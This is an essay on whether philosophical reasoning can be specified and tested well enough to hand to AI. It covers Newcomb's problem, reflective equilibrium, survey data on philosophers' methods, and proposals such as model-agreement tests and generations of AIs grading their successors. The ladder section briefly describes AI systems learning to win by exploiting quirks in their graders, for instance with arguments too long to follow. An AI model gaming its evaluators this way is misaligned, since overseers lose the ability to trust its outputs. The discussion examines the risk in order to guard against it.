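| Opaque box is full | 495 players win $1,000,000 each | 5 players win $1,001,000 each |
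| Opaque box is empty | 5 players win nothing | 495 players win $1,000 each |
| Average winnings | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Someone who wants to choose a decision theory without taking sides on Newcomb's problem might score each theory by how much its followers win on average. By this score, taking one box is better by $979,000. Another person might score theories by what each act causes. The act does not change what is in the opaque box, so this person compares players whose boxes have the same contents. Those who take both boxes get $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty, so by this score taking both is always better.

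Both people did the arithmetic correctly, but neither was neutral, because choosing the scoring method largely chose the answer. People who take both boxes know that those who take only one win more. One commenter on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* was baffled by someone who admitted this and still argued for taking both. Another replied that the difference in winnings is practically part of the problem statement, so anyone who is surprised has probably misunderstood the other side. The philosopher David Lewis, who favoured taking both boxes, thought the predictor had arranged to reward irrational people.

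The reply also said that some people who take both boxes believe a choice isn't real if it follows inevitably from the past and the laws of physics. They therefore set aside the possibility that they are perfectly predictable, and use whatever freedom they have to collect the extra $1,000. For these people, which scoring method is right depends on another object-level question, that of free will, which is one of the oldest and most disputed in philosophy.

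Some choices of method come close to choosing an answer, but not all do. A rule for scoring decision theories is already very close to being a decision theory. Much more general methods, such as writing out each argument and checking that its conclusion follows, favour neither side of the dispute over Newcomb's problem, but they don't settle it either, because both sides have valid arguments. Half the participants would probably reject a method specific enough to settle it.

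Mathematicians avoided this difficulty because they could test the rules of logic on undisputed proofs before trusting them on open questions. To do the same for Newcomb's problem, we would need decisions on which people agree but the two scores differ. Everyday choices won't work, because both scores usually give the same result.

### Adjusting both at once

There are a few such decisions. Suppose a gene gives most of its carriers a fatal disease and also makes people enjoy chewing gum, though gum itself is harmless. People who chew gum die younger on average, so scoring a choice by the average results of the people who make it counts against chewing gum. Yet almost everyone agrees that avoiding gum would be pointless, because it would not remove the gene. This is a reason to prefer scoring choices by what they cause.

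Another case, which goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, points the other way. A traveller is stranded in the desert without cash. A driver who is extremely good at reading people will give the traveller a lift to town only if the traveller will pay $100 on arrival. Once the traveller is safe in town, paying causes nothing but the loss of $100. A traveller who judges acts by what they cause would therefore not pay. The driver can see this and leaves the traveller in the desert. Many people think following a good decision theory should not mean dying to save $100.

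Some theorists responded by looking for a theory that fits both cases. In 2009 Dai proposed updateless decision theory, in which, roughly, an agent chooses the policy that would have been best to adopt before it learned which situation it was in. Its supporters argue that such an agent takes one box, pays the driver and still chews gum. Critics object that paying a driver after the journey is over achieves nothing, even if it was useful to be the kind of person who pays. They would rather give up the judgement that the traveller should pay than give up the principle.

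This way of working is called reflective equilibrium. Nelson Goodman described it in 1955 while discussing rules of inference. He argued that we should change a rule if it leads to a conclusion we refuse to accept, and give up a conclusion if it breaks a rule we refuse to change. Rules and conclusions are supported by their agreement with each other. John Rawls gave the procedure its name in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and applied it to ethics, where people adjust moral principles and their considered judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. In the wider version that he and Norman Daniels later developed, people also take account of rival theories and relevant facts about society and human psychology.

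Reflective equilibrium is a middle way between the positions Chisholm called methodism and particularism. It lets us begin with a rough method and some judgements we are fairly sure of, expecting to revise both, so we don't have to finish work on either before starting on the other. The dependence between method and answers is then much less of a problem, because our initial answers only have to be good enough to expose some of the method's mistakes.

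Williamson describes something similar in his own research. Disputes about how philosophers argue led him to study more general habits of thought, and what he learned gave him reasons to revise the way philosophers argue. People usually judge an "if" sentence, for instance, by supposing that the first half is true and asking whether the second half then seems right. This works badly when the first half is impossible. The sentence "if there were a largest prime, there would be a larger prime" seems true, because Euclid's proof shows that a larger one would have to exist. But it also seems false, because a number larger than the largest prime can't be prime. Philosophers often ask what would follow if a rival theory were true. If the theory is impossible, their answers may be just as unreliable.

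However, reflective equilibrium has no rule for what to give up when a theory conflicts with a judgment about a case. According to one widely used theory of meaning, two sentences express the same thing if they are true in exactly the same possible situations. Williamson considers a square floor with 17 tiles along each side. "There are 17<sup>2</sup> tiles" and "There are 289 tiles" are true in the same situations, so by this theory they express the same thing. But someone who is bad at multiplication might believe only the first. Frege would have taken this as a reason to look for a theory that makes finer distinctions between meanings. Williamson does not think such a theory would solve the problem, since similar puzzles arise even for words with the same meaning, such as "furze" and "gorse". Both philosophers accept the case but draw different conclusions from it.

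In ethics, this freedom affects the answers directly. In the 1970s, the utilitarian Peter Singer objected to Rawls's procedure, arguing that many moral judgements are relics of religion, custom or evolution, and that a sound theory need not fit them. People who give particular judgements little weight will more easily accept that we should kill one patient to save five with the organs, while people who give them a lot of weight will probably reject any theory that implies this. As with Newcomb's problem, people's views about the method tend to match their views about the answer.

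An AI could still help with the procedure before anyone has settled such disputes. A reply to the reader with the hot potato imagined a service that asks people questions simpler than the problem of qualia, then shows them what their answers imply about it, given some way of reconciling those answers. People could try different ways of reconciling them and see how much the result changes. If it hardly changes, they can go ahead without agreeing on the method. If it changes a lot, they at least know that they have to decide which method to use.

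### How much has to come first

The researcher-year estimates can help determine when a method that depends on earlier answers is no longer worth pursuing. Suppose again that answering one question takes 100 researcher-years with a one-in-five chance of success, or an average of 500 researcher-years per answer. A method that would cover 20 questions and has a one-in-twenty chance of success is worth pursuing if finding it takes no more than 500 researcher-years. Now suppose that philosophers have to answer ten of the 20 questions before they can look for the method. The method can then add only ten more answers, so the limit falls to 250 researcher-years. But the first ten answers should make the method easier to find. If they double its chance of success, the limit returns to 500 researcher-years.

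If philosophers had to answer 19 of the questions first, the method would be nearly worthless, because only one would be left. It would also be a poor use of effort if nobody needed the early questions answered for their own sake. The ten answers would then take 5,000 researcher-years. With its chance of success doubled to one in ten, the method would yield two useful answers on average, while the same effort spent directly on the useful questions would yield ten.

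The questions the critic listed are not a detour of this kind. Dai himself thinks a powerful AI would need decision theory, epistemology and metaphysics in any case. Philosophers who work on them now would be getting answers they want anyway, along with material for a method. On these assumptions, the objection doesn't defeat the plan, but it does mean metaphilosophers should not expect to get far on their own.

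It is harder to say whether people already have enough answers to start. Dai once joked that it had been a mistake to invent logic and scientific method before solving metaphilosophy, because they sped up technology much more than philosophy. One reader replied that nobody could have understood philosophy or values without mathematics and logic. Another thought nobody knows whether that is true, and pointed out that Darwin worked out most of the theory of natural selection with very little mathematics. Dai added, more seriously, that philosophers should have tried much harder to solve metaphilosophy while the success of mathematics and science gave them extra influence. This suggests he thinks they knew enough to begin.

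Some of this can be tested with little effort. Philosophers could take the few disputes they agree are over, such as the one about the verification criterion, and try to state what ended them in a form that applies elsewhere. They could then see whether it makes any difference to a dispute that is still going on. If the same two or three devices keep working, it may already be possible to find the critic's generators. If every dispute seems to have ended for its own reasons, then probably either people need many more answers first or there are no generators to find.

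The dependence is most worrying in ethics. Bentham's Bulldog hopes that a world with a great deal of AI labour could design a reliable way for AIs to answer philosophical questions, but concedes that the designers might first need to be able to answer questions whose answers nobody can check. In decision theory, a method can build on some cases where nearly everyone agrees. Someone who wants to know how much an insect's suffering matters can start from the agreed wrongness of torturing a child, but still has to decide which features of the child made it wrong. The insect may matter a great deal if the reason is the child's ability to suffer, but hardly at all if it is the child's future as a person. Both explanations fit the agreed case, so whoever builds the method has to choose between them or find a case that distinguishes them and doesn't involve insects.

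## Is metaphilosophy harder than the questions it would replace, or only less studied?

In 2010 Dai thought that metaphilosophy might be slightly easier than the rest of philosophy, or at least that people had spent less effort on it. If hardly anyone has worked on it, it could still be hard, but the fact that it is unsolved is only weak evidence of that. But philosophers have written about philosophy for as long as they have done it, so it isn't obvious that metaphilosophy is neglected.

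### The academic field

The journal *Metaphilosophy* has existed since 1970, and Williamson's 2007 book *The Philosophy of Philosophy*, which defends armchair reasoning in philosophy, prompted much further work on method. Williamson argues that when people judge that someone who reads the time from a stopped clock does not know the time, they use the same ability as when they judge that a vase would have broken if someone had dropped it. If so, thought experiments need no special faculty of philosophical insight.

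Williamson also advises other philosophers to prefer precision to profundity, build formal models whose predictions they can test, and accept constraints from other disciplines. Greg Restall (2025), a logician at the University of St Andrews, summarises this advice in *Must Do “Must Do Better” Better*. The advice is sensible, but it is far from an algorithm, because a precise argument can still start from false premises.

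Philosophers have a related debate about whether philosophy makes progress. At least a dozen books and articles on it came out between 2004 and 2020, six of them in 2017. In 2011 Eric Dietrich argued that there is no progress. He imagined Aristotle visiting a modern university, where the physics lectures would bewilder him but he could soon join in the philosophy seminar. David Chalmers took a more moderate view in 2015. He measured progress by convergence on the truth, and concluded that philosophers have converged much less on the big questions of their field than scientists have on theirs. Peter van Inwagen had already remarked that if most philosophers agree on any thesis, it is a negative one.

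Daniel Stoljar replied in 2017 that philosophy looks stagnant partly because philosophers give new problems the names of old ones. For example, Descartes's critics asked how an immaterial mind could move a body. Few philosophers now believe in such a mind, and "the mind-body problem" now usually means the problem of how brain activity could produce experience. Stoljar's point seems right, and it also applies to metaphilosophy. Few people today would defend the verification criterion, so work on method has at least eliminated some answers.

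Most of this literature is about how well philosophy is doing or what kind of subject it is. Someone who wanted to build a machine that reasons well about ethics would find useful material in it but few instructions.

### What philosophers think about method

In late 2020 PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, invited 7,685 philosophers to take a survey, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 42% accepted or leaned towards the view that philosophy has made a lot of progress, 47% chose a little and 4% chose none. Asked how much philosophical knowledge there is, 56% chose a lot, 33% a little and 4% none. The respondents were judging their own profession, and philosophers who were more discouraged about it may have been less likely to complete the survey.

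The editors also asked which methods are the most useful or important, and let respondents accept or reject each one separately.

| Method | Accept or lean towards | Reject or lean against |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual analysis | 71% | 12% |
| Empirical philosophy | 60% | 14% |
| Formal philosophy | 56% | 13% |
| Intuition-based philosophy | 49% | 29% |
| Linguistic philosophy | 46% | 22% |
| Conceptual engineering | 39% | 21% |
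| Experimental philosophy | 33% | 36% |

Conceptual analysts try to define concepts people already have, such as knowledge, while conceptual engineers try to replace concepts with better ones. Experimental philosophers run studies of people's intuitions. In PhilPapers' *Editors' thoughts*, the editors wondered whether they should have left out empirical and formal philosophy as too broad. They had omitted phenomenology and pragmatism, partly to avoid seeming to rank whole traditions.

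The list contains no method that nearly everyone accepts. Some philosophers reject even conceptual analysis, and three in ten reject intuition, on which conceptual analysts rely heavily. Respondents also split over metaphilosophical naturalism, roughly the view that philosophy should be continuous with natural science, with 50% for it and 31% against. They agreed more on several object-level questions. For instance, 80% accepted that there is an external world we can know about, and 67% accepted atheism. Philosophers therefore seem to agree no more about how to do philosophy than about some of its most famous problems.

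That is only weak evidence that questions of method are harder, since most respondents have presumably spent much less time on them. The figures are more useful for checking Dai's guess that metaphilosophy will take at least several decades, which he based on metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics. In the survey, 62% favoured moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, and 26% opposed it. The most popular of five views on the foundations of mathematics, that mathematics describes structures rather than particular objects, was favoured by only 21%. Both fields took roughly their modern form more than a century ago. If metaphilosophy resembles them, several decades looks optimistic.

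### Specifying philosophy for a machine

Hardly anyone has tried to specify philosophical reasoning precisely enough for an AI to use it. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai described four people he knew in AI safety. One expected that the first powerful AI would soon make digital copies of human minds and could leave philosophy to them. Another had an unpublished idea for making AIs good at philosophy. A third kept metaphilosophy in mind while working on other things, and the fourth thought it important and neglected but felt better suited to a different problem. Dai had also listened to every recent podcast on AI risk he could find without hearing anyone mention the subject.

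There has been a little more activity since then, including Forethought's interview with Dai, its guest post by Bentham's Bulldog, and an essay competition on the automation of wisdom and philosophy. One of the prize-winning essays, *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* by Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, is probably the clearest recent attempt at a specification. Ruthenis argues that the core of philosophical reasoning is finding new ontologies. An ontology here is a small set of concepts that divides some part of the world into pieces people can study separately. Chemistry has atoms, molecules and reactions, and economics has agents, resources and trades.

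A good ontology is compact and fairly accurate, and it works for every system in its domain. Phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning materials released, failed the last requirement. Wood loses weight when it burns, so phlogiston had to have positive weight, but metals gain weight, so in them it had to have negative weight.

Ruthenis borrows a formal version of this idea from John Wentworth, another alignment researcher. Let *L*<sub>1</sub>, *L*<sub>2</sub> and so on be detailed facts, and let *H* be a candidate concept. *H* is a good concept for those facts if, for each *L*<sub>*i*</sub>,

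*P*(*L*<sub>*i*</sub> | *H*, all the other facts) ≈ *P*(*L*<sub>*i*</sub> | *H*).

Once we know *H*, we learn almost nothing more about *L*<sub>*i*</sub> from the other facts. Suppose half the patients at a clinic have flu. Of those with flu, 80% have a fever and 80% have a cough, and of those without it, 10% have each. The two symptoms are otherwise unrelated. Overall, 45% of patients have a fever, but 72% of those who cough have one. Among patients with flu, 80% have a fever whether or not they cough. The concept of flu explains the connection between the symptoms, so a doctor who knows that a patient has flu can consider fever and cough separately.

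On Ruthenis's account, someone who diagnoses a patient with flu is applying an ontology, which can take great skill but isn't philosophical reasoning. Someone who has seen only fevers and coughs and comes up with the idea of flu is reasoning philosophically, whether or not they work in a philosophy department. This would explain why solved problems leave philosophy, since once people have the right concepts, specialists can work on a subject without thinking about the rest of the world.

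The definition is an achievement because it gives a fairly exact test for one kind of philosophical success, but it offers much less guidance on how to succeed. Ruthenis suggests that people generate possible concepts half at random and discard the bad ones, but must also have some method for narrowing the search, since they would hardly succeed otherwise. An algorithm for philosophy would have to include this method. Ruthenis also leaves open how to choose the initial facts, though one option is to look for any collection of facts that has a good concept.

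Choosing the facts is especially awkward in ethics. Ruthenis thinks people learn their moral feelings without being able to see the rules behind them, and recover the rules by experiment. To find out whether stealing feels wrong because it is unfair or because they might get caught, they can imagine a theft that nobody could discover. They can then combine such rules into a more general one, such as not wanting to hurt people, and combine many people's rules into the values of a society. But somebody has to decide whose feelings to include, and Ruthenis admits that an "ought" enters here, since whether to count the feelings of violent criminals, for example, is itself a moral question.

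The test also can't settle disputes in which everyone makes the same predictions. People who take one box in Newcomb's problem and people who take two can agree on every probability in it, so neither side's concepts are more accurate. Ruthenis suggests that when experts disagree about the right concepts, as in psychology, probably nobody has found them yet. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it can fail. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents move, but most geologists didn't accept this for about fifty years.

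A different approach starts with a mathematical theory of agents, or systems that form beliefs and pursue goals. One commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* thought that researchers could use such a theory to model agents thinking about philosophical questions, and that each model would answer a special case of metaphilosophy. Until then, the commenter was content to judge an answer by whether it seems intuitive, consistent and simple after enough reflection. Each part of this informal standard has a possible formal counterpart. For example, a preference for simplicity could correspond to a prior like Solomonoff's, and an intuition to a judgement whose workings the agent can't inspect. Another reader pointed out that philosophers disagree partly because intuitions vary between people.

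Conceptual analysis, the most popular method in the survey, is also a candidate. Another commenter on the same post described it as a search for conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for a concept to apply. Philosophers test a proposed definition by imagining cases. Someone might think that a raven must be black, then imagine a bird just like a raven but with dark grey feathers. Most people would still call it a raven, so the definition is wrong. The commenter compared concepts to what a neural network learns when it recognises chairs, since the network can classify examples correctly although nobody can read a definition out of it.

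Dai asked what an AI should do when people's intuitions differ or nearly everyone's are wrong. The commenter thought that people rarely have completely different intuitions, and that in most paradoxes a hidden ambiguity gives the same person conflicting ones. In Newcomb's problem, the right answer might be to take both boxes if the question is which decision is most useful in this situation, and to take one if the question is what the most useful general rule for making decisions would recommend. This plausibly explains why people disagree, but an AI facing the boxes would still have to decide which question to act on.

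### What the lack of progress shows

Suppose someone starts out thinking it is equally likely that metaphilosophy is tractable and that it isn't. Let *e* be the chance that, if it is tractable, the work done so far would have produced visible progress. To keep things simple, assume that work on an intractable problem never produces any. By Bayes' rule, after seeing no progress, the probability that the problem is tractable is

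(1 − *e*) / (2 − *e*).

If people had made a serious effort, *e* might be 0.8, and the probability would fall from 50% to about 17%. If they made so little effort that *e* is only 0.1, the probability falls only to about 47%. These inputs, including the initial 50%, are illustrative. The same lack of progress can be fairly strong evidence or almost none, depending on how hard people have tried.

Dai's own reports fit the case in which little effort has been made. Few people had tried when he wrote *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*, and his lack of progress by 2023 mostly reflects one person working alone for about ten years. If the relevant effort also includes Descartes, Leibniz, Kant, Husserl and the Vienna Circle, *e* must be much higher. At *e* = 0.5, the probability falls to about 33%. But most of these people did not have modern logic or a theory of computation. One commenter on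 Dai's shortform posts thought that academic philosophers had been competent but lacked the right tools, and that theoretical computer science now makes philosophical problems tractable. Another replied that putting a question into that form usually removes whatever made people care about it. If the first commenter is right, the older failures shouldn't raise *e* by much.

The same calculation applies to the questions that metaphilosophy would replace. Many people have worked on free will for more than two thousand years. If *e* is 0.95 for such a question, the probability that it is tractable falls to about 5%. This is probably the best way to defend Dai's remark about effort. It is enough for him that people have much better evidence that the other questions are hard than that metaphilosophy is, even if there is no evidence that metaphilosophy is easy.

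However, this comparison assumes that both problems start at 50%, and metaphilosophy might deserve a lower figure. If a method for philosophy requires an answer to one of the old questions, such as what consciousness is, then metaphilosophy can't be easier to solve than that question. If the probability of solving consciousness were 5%, the probability of solving metaphilosophy could be at most 5%, however little people had studied it.

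Dai said he became interested in science at about 10, the philosophy of science at 15, probability at 20, decision theory at 25 and metaphilosophy at 35. He thought each step had left behind something like 90–99% of the people who were with him. If 100 million people shared the first interest, between one and 10,000 would remain after four steps. On this account, few people have tried to solve metaphilosophy mainly because few develop all the interests that lead to it.

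Other readers gave further reasons. One, a former philosophy graduate student, guessed that a few hundred people a year follow a path like Dai's, decide that they will never answer all the questions, and settle for publishing in some specialised area. This reader also noticed that philosophers have an incentive to be dogmatic on the job market. A professor had told this reader that it helps to leave an interesting flaw in a paper without mentioning it, because reviewers who notice that they could easily publish a reply will be keener to see the paper in print. Another reader thought that few people usually take up an idea promoted by one person without an institution, and that others may be working on the same problem but calling it something like "metacognition" because they look down on philosophy.

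Some people leave because they think the subject itself is confused, including one sceptic who had followed a similar path and then "jumped back down" after deciding that most of the higher levels were confusing nonsense. Ruthenis believes that the field stays small because it has no agreed definitions, so newcomers can't learn a standard body of skills, nobody can measure success, and it is hard to argue for funding. If so, people neglect metaphilosophy partly because it is hard to start, so neglect alone doesn't explain the lack of progress.

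Progress could also be hard to see. One commenter asked how anyone would know if somebody had quietly made progress on metaphilosophy, and guessed that we would find out only if it worked on a large scale. That would lower *e* too, but it wouldn't help Dai, because a solution that other people can't recognise would be little use as a standard for AI.

### Is philosophy a special case?

Dai has another reason to expect metaphilosophy to be hard. Philosophy has no counterpart, even an imperfect one, to logic in mathematics or Solomonoff induction in science, and the methods of science and philosophy don't look very similar to him.

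Williamson would probably deny that there is anything so unusual to explain. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* describes his view, anti-exceptionalism, on which philosophy is a science, though like mathematics not a natural one, and differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other. On this view, philosophy aims at knowledge of its subject. Someone who studies knowledge is interested in knowledge itself rather than the word "knowledge", as an ornithologist is interested in birds rather than the word "bird". Progress comes mostly from small contributions by thousands of people rather than the visions of a few geniuses.

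Williamson usually defends this by arguing that a supposed difference between philosophy and science misdescribes philosophy, misdescribes science, or doesn't matter. The post's writer does not think Williamson has made this kind of argument against Dai, though it isn't hard to guess how he might.

He could say that Dai misdescribes science. No chemist uses Solomonoff induction, and chemistry was successful long before anyone thought of it. It may be a good theory of ideal prediction, but people understand much less exactly how working scientists make discoveries.

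He could also say that Dai misdescribes philosophy, since philosophers use logic too. They can't decide by logic alone which premises to accept, but mathematicians have a similar problem with their axioms. The continuum hypothesis says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel showed that the standard axioms can't disprove it, and Paul Cohen showed that they can't prove it. In the PhilPapers survey, 38% of the 478 who answered thought the hypothesis has a definite truth value and 29% thought it doesn't. To settle it, mathematicians would need to agree on a new axiom, which they couldn't choose by logic alone.

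This seems to narrow the gap considerably without closing it. Most mathematicians can spend a whole career on problems that the standard axioms settle, whereas philosophers who disagree about ethics usually reach a disputed premise within a few steps. Dai could accept that both fields have the same weakness and add that philosophers run into it all the time. That difference of degree might be compatible with Williamson's view, but it would still make metaphilosophy a much bigger job than the theory of mathematics was.

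Several commenters on the same post looked for a difference in kind between philosophy and fields like physics and mathematics. One argued that physicists and mathematicians fix their basic terms and then move on, while philosophers also have to study how people form categories, and must use categories to do so. The post's writer saw only a difference of degree, replying that every science uses words and concepts that could mislead the people working in it. Another commenter thought that philosophers get stuck in wrong answers more easily, because contradictions are less obvious than in mathematics and philosophers rarely get evidence from the world that they are mistaken.

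Restall's criticism raises a different problem for Williamson. Following his own advice, Williamson has reached surprising conclusions, including that everything that exists exists necessarily and that we know all logical truths. Restall argues that these depend on an unusual view of logic and meaning, and lose their support on a more orthodox one. Not all logicians agree about logic either. In the survey, 54% of philosophers favoured classical logic and 26% a non-classical alternative. If two experts who both value precision can disagree about what the formal tools show, precise tools don't amount to a settled method.

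Ludwig Wittgenstein rejected the view, which Dai and Williamson share, that philosophy is a search for general truths. He thought philosophy clarifies language. For example, the puzzle of whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody is there goes away once people separate sound waves from the experience of hearing. If all philosophical problems were like this, people would already understand the method fairly well, and metaphilosophy might be close to solved.

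One commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* who sympathised with Wittgenstein thought that Dai overestimates the difficulty, perhaps by confusing uncertainty about a question that has an answer with indecision between two incompatible ways of reasoning. Further research can reduce uncertainty, but someone who is undecided has to choose. The commenter's example was the disagreement between philosophers who talk about objective reasons and philosophers who find the idea too obscure to use. Neither group can refute the other, so a newcomer has to pick one.

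This would make metaphilosophy easier by giving up some of the questions, as the verification criterion did. Learning that people use "matters" in two senses may well make a government's decision on a pesticide clearer, and might remove some of the disagreement, but officials would still have to decide how much weight to give to insects.

### Is there anything to find?

Some people think metaphilosophy is unsolved because it isn't the kind of problem that has a solution. One sceptic argued that the concept is too broad, because a category that contains everything is usually a sign of confusion. Another reader argued that a solution is impossible because of results such as Turing's proof that some problems have no general method of solution.

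Philosophy's breadth alone doesn't seem to rule out a good theory of philosophical reasoning. Mathematics is enormous, and Turing's result applies to it directly, yet logic is still a good theory of mathematical proof.

A more serious worry is that philosophical questions have too little in common. The commenter who favoured a theory of agents defined philosophy as all the areas where people have no agreed criteria for success, and thought the reasons for this might be partly coincidental. Philosophy might then be a category like weeds, which are grouped together because people don't want them, not because they share a biology. If so, people might work out a method for each subject, such as ethics or the philosophy of mathematics, but each would be a separate project, and metaphilosophy would lose the advantage of covering many questions at once.

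Another reader suggested starting with a set of interesting questions about how people reason and looking for a natural group among them later. This would not require assuming that philosophy is a single thing. It would also fit Ruthenis's account, in which the process that produces new concepts appears in physics and business as well as philosophy, so the boundaries of the academic subject don't matter much.

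The sceptic's other reason was that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, and people might just be making things up based on their upbringing and surroundings. The sceptic allowed that someone could still find something deep, as Turing and Church did when they converged on the same notion of computation. So far, attempts to define philosophical reasoning haven't converged in that way.

A further comment suggested, more specifically, that what counts as wise philosophy may be partly up to the reasoner. Capable AIs could have almost any final goals, and philosophers say that a reasoner's starting probabilities, and perhaps its decision theory, are also partly up to the reasoner. Two AIs might reason flawlessly from the same evidence but disagree about whether a vast population of people with lives barely worth living would be better than a small, happy one. An AI that prefers simple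 theories might say yes, and one that gives more weight to intuition might say no. If neither preference is a mistake, the AIs may still disagree however long they think.

One reader argued that metaphilosophy can't be ignored even if there is no correct method. If there is one, people might be able to leave the search for it to an AI that is better at searching. If there isn't, they have to decide for themselves which ways of reasoning they endorse before they delegate important questions to something smarter than they are. Otherwise, the AI will reason in whatever way its training happened to produce, and nobody could call the result an error that it ought to correct. The sceptic thought this was "not an unreasonable position", but replied that the best way to make such a choice would be to improve how people coordinate and reason together, which would first require more time.

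The reader's argument seems right about the order in which things have to happen, and it changes what makes the problem hard. People would no longer have to discover something philosophers have failed to find since Descartes, but they would have to agree on a choice, or at least on who makes it. The survey suggests that professional philosophers are not close to agreeing, even though they are a small group with similar training. AIs could make the choice easier by showing people what conclusions each way of reasoning leads to, as long as they don't also push people towards one.

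## Can a way of doing philosophy be tested when its answers cannot be checked?

Whether people discover the right way of doing philosophy or merely agree on one, they will want evidence that it works before they give it to an AI. They have no known answers to the most important questions to compare with its conclusions. But people often trust a method without being able to check each result. A doctor trusts a thermometer without already knowing the patient's temperature, because the maker tested it in water at known temperatures. Dai's bet on the method looks much better if a way of doing philosophy can be tested similarly.

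### A machine that never announces its answer

*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* compares philosophy to Schmidhuber's General Turing Machine, which can keep editing its output forever, whereas an ordinary Turing machine writes its answer and stops.

This freedom lets a General Turing Machine determine, for every program, whether the program will ever stop, which Turing proved no ordinary machine can do. It can write "no", run the program, and change its answer to "yes" if the program stops. It makes at most one change and always ends up with the right answer. But it can't always signal that its answer is final. If it could, an ordinary machine could wait for the signal and copy the answer, which Turing's proof rules out. Even a long wait doesn't show that a "no" is final. In 1989 researchers found a Turing machine with only five internal states that runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops,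 so the answer would still be "no" after 40 million steps.

If philosophy works in the same way, no test can certify that a philosophical answer is final. But a method can be much easier to verify than its answers. Anyone who reads the machine's instructions can prove in a few lines that it will eventually be right about every program, even though they can't always tell whether its current answer about a particular program will change. That proof depends on having the instructions and knowing exactly what it means for a program to stop. We have no comparable definition of a right answer about insects, and nobody can read the instructions for how humans do philosophy.

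Dai considered training an AI to imitate philosophers instead, but saw no good way to know that the imitation would end up with the same answers. Similarly, if a copy of the machine gave up after 40 million steps, anyone who compared the two for that long would find no difference between them, but the copy would be wrong forever about the five-state machine.

A commenter on the post described philosophy as "weakly verifiable argumentation". Checking one step of a formal proof takes a small, fixed amount of work. Philosophers have no agreed list of permitted steps, so someone may always find an argument against a step, and someone else an argument against that one. The commenter thought philosophers could still make progress if they had a good way to predict which arguments would hold up. The tests proposed for AI philosophers are meant to show whether an AI can make such predictions.

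### Agreement among models

Another commenter proposed the agreement test. Developers would compare the conclusions of several models of philosophical reasoning with one another and with conclusions the models had not seen, reached by people reasoning under protected conditions. They would then improve the models and repeat the comparison. If the models kept agreeing, the developers would choose actions that most of the models rated as good. The models' answers could differ, as long as each model rated the others' answers as acceptable and not disastrous.

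The test assumes that the models do not share their mistakes. Suppose five models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make mistakes independently. All five are right 32.8% of the time and all five are wrong 0.03% of the time, so when they agree they are right 99.9% of the time. Now suppose that on one question in ten they have all learned the same wrong answer from human writing, and that their other mistakes are still independent. Each model can still be right 80% of the time, so checking one model's accuracy would not reveal the difference, but when all five agree they are right only 83% of the time.

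Developers could reduce the overlap by making the models more different. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) suggests that groups with different political affiliations should each train their own truth-seeking AIs and see whether these converge. Carl Shulman, whose ideas influenced that essay, expects them to. He points out that religions have incompatible creation stories, yet scientists from all of them agree about when the dinosaurs lived. Convergence would be good evidence against political bias, but weaker evidence against mistakes that every group makes. Asking only that nobody finds an answer disastrous doesn't remove those mistakes either, since a panel of ancient Greek thinkers, for example, would probably have found a slave economy acceptable.

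The test can also miss whole kinds of problems, as Dai objected. A committee in 1950 might write 300 decision problems to compare two models, one that judges acts by what they cause and one that judges them by what they are evidence for. The models would agree on all 300, because the two methods give the same result in ordinary decisions. If they disagreed on 1% of such problems, they would have only about a 5% chance of agreeing on all 300, so the committee could be fairly confident that the true rate was lower. But the models would disagree completely about Newcomb's problem, which did not exist until about 1960.

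The committee could have asked the models to invent new kinds of problems, and a good model might have come up with Newcomb's problem. That seems well worth doing, although nobody would know how many kinds were still missing.

### The ladder

Bentham's Bulldog compares the ladder, in which each generation of AIs grades the next, to existing work on supervising AIs that are more capable than their supervisors. Human philosophers start by designing evaluations and grading the first AIs, which developers then modify to score higher. If philosophers can assess work somewhat above their own level, this should produce AIs that are better at philosophy than most philosophers.

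The graders would judge the quality of the reasoning, not whether they agree with the conclusion. Bentham's Bulldog allows an exception for conclusions so bad that something must have gone wrong, such as that the Earth is flat. The exception is sensible but hard to limit, because many philosophers would say the same of the claim that insects matter more than people, and an AI might have a good argument for it.

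The plan assumes that people can recognise better philosophy than they can write. This is often true. Many people can see that Derek Parfit's work is very good, and few could have written it. But they also know what thousands of other readers thought of it. Without that help, experts can miss the value of a new idea. When Frege published his logic in 1879, the logicians Ernst Schröder and John Venn reviewed it and preferred the existing notation. Good work seems easiest to recognise when it contains a counterexample that readers can test for themselves, as Gettier's did.

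Bentham's Bulldog admits that graders might eventually become unable to recognise work better than their own, but thinks it would be a bit surprising if the ability stopped abruptly. A gradual decline could also cause trouble. Suppose, on an invented scale, that human philosophers are at level 100 and can recognise work up to level 110. If each generation of AIs can recognise work 10 points above its own level, the tenth generation reaches level 200. If the margin halves each time, the generations reach 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, but never pass 120. In both cases, the first few steps would look like success.

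Training can also reward arguments that exploit the graders' flaws. In 2019, Dai considered a simple version in which developers train a model to evaluate arguments and then search for the arguments it rates most highly. He thought there was some chance that this would work well. However, such a search can find arguments that exploit quirks in the evaluator, and it leaves out how philosophers come up with ideas and how their standards change as they think. The ladder goes further because its graders change from one generation to the next, but each generation still learns to produce whatever the last one rewards. An argument could win by being too long for the grader to follow. Experiments on how well current models judge arguments can show how serious this problem is on the first steps, but not on later ones.

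In a September 2026 Forethought interview, the interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, was sceptical that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works as well as it needs to. If each generation had a 95% chance of rewarding better philosophy rather than something that resembles it, the chance of getting through ten generations without a mistake would be about 60%. A later generation might correct an earlier mistake, but it might also have inherited the standards that caused it. Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several different lines of AIs and trusting them where they agree. This is a form of the agreement test, so it works only to the extent that the lines are independent.

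### Rules that work on checkable questions

In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman proposed finding out which rules of reasoning do best on questions whose answers can be checked, then using those rules on questions whose answers can't. Developers can already train an AI to follow rules written in ordinary language, with another AI judging whether a response follows them. If that works reliably, they can produce reasoning that follows any rule they can describe, measure how each rule affects accuracy, and choose a small set of rules that does well.

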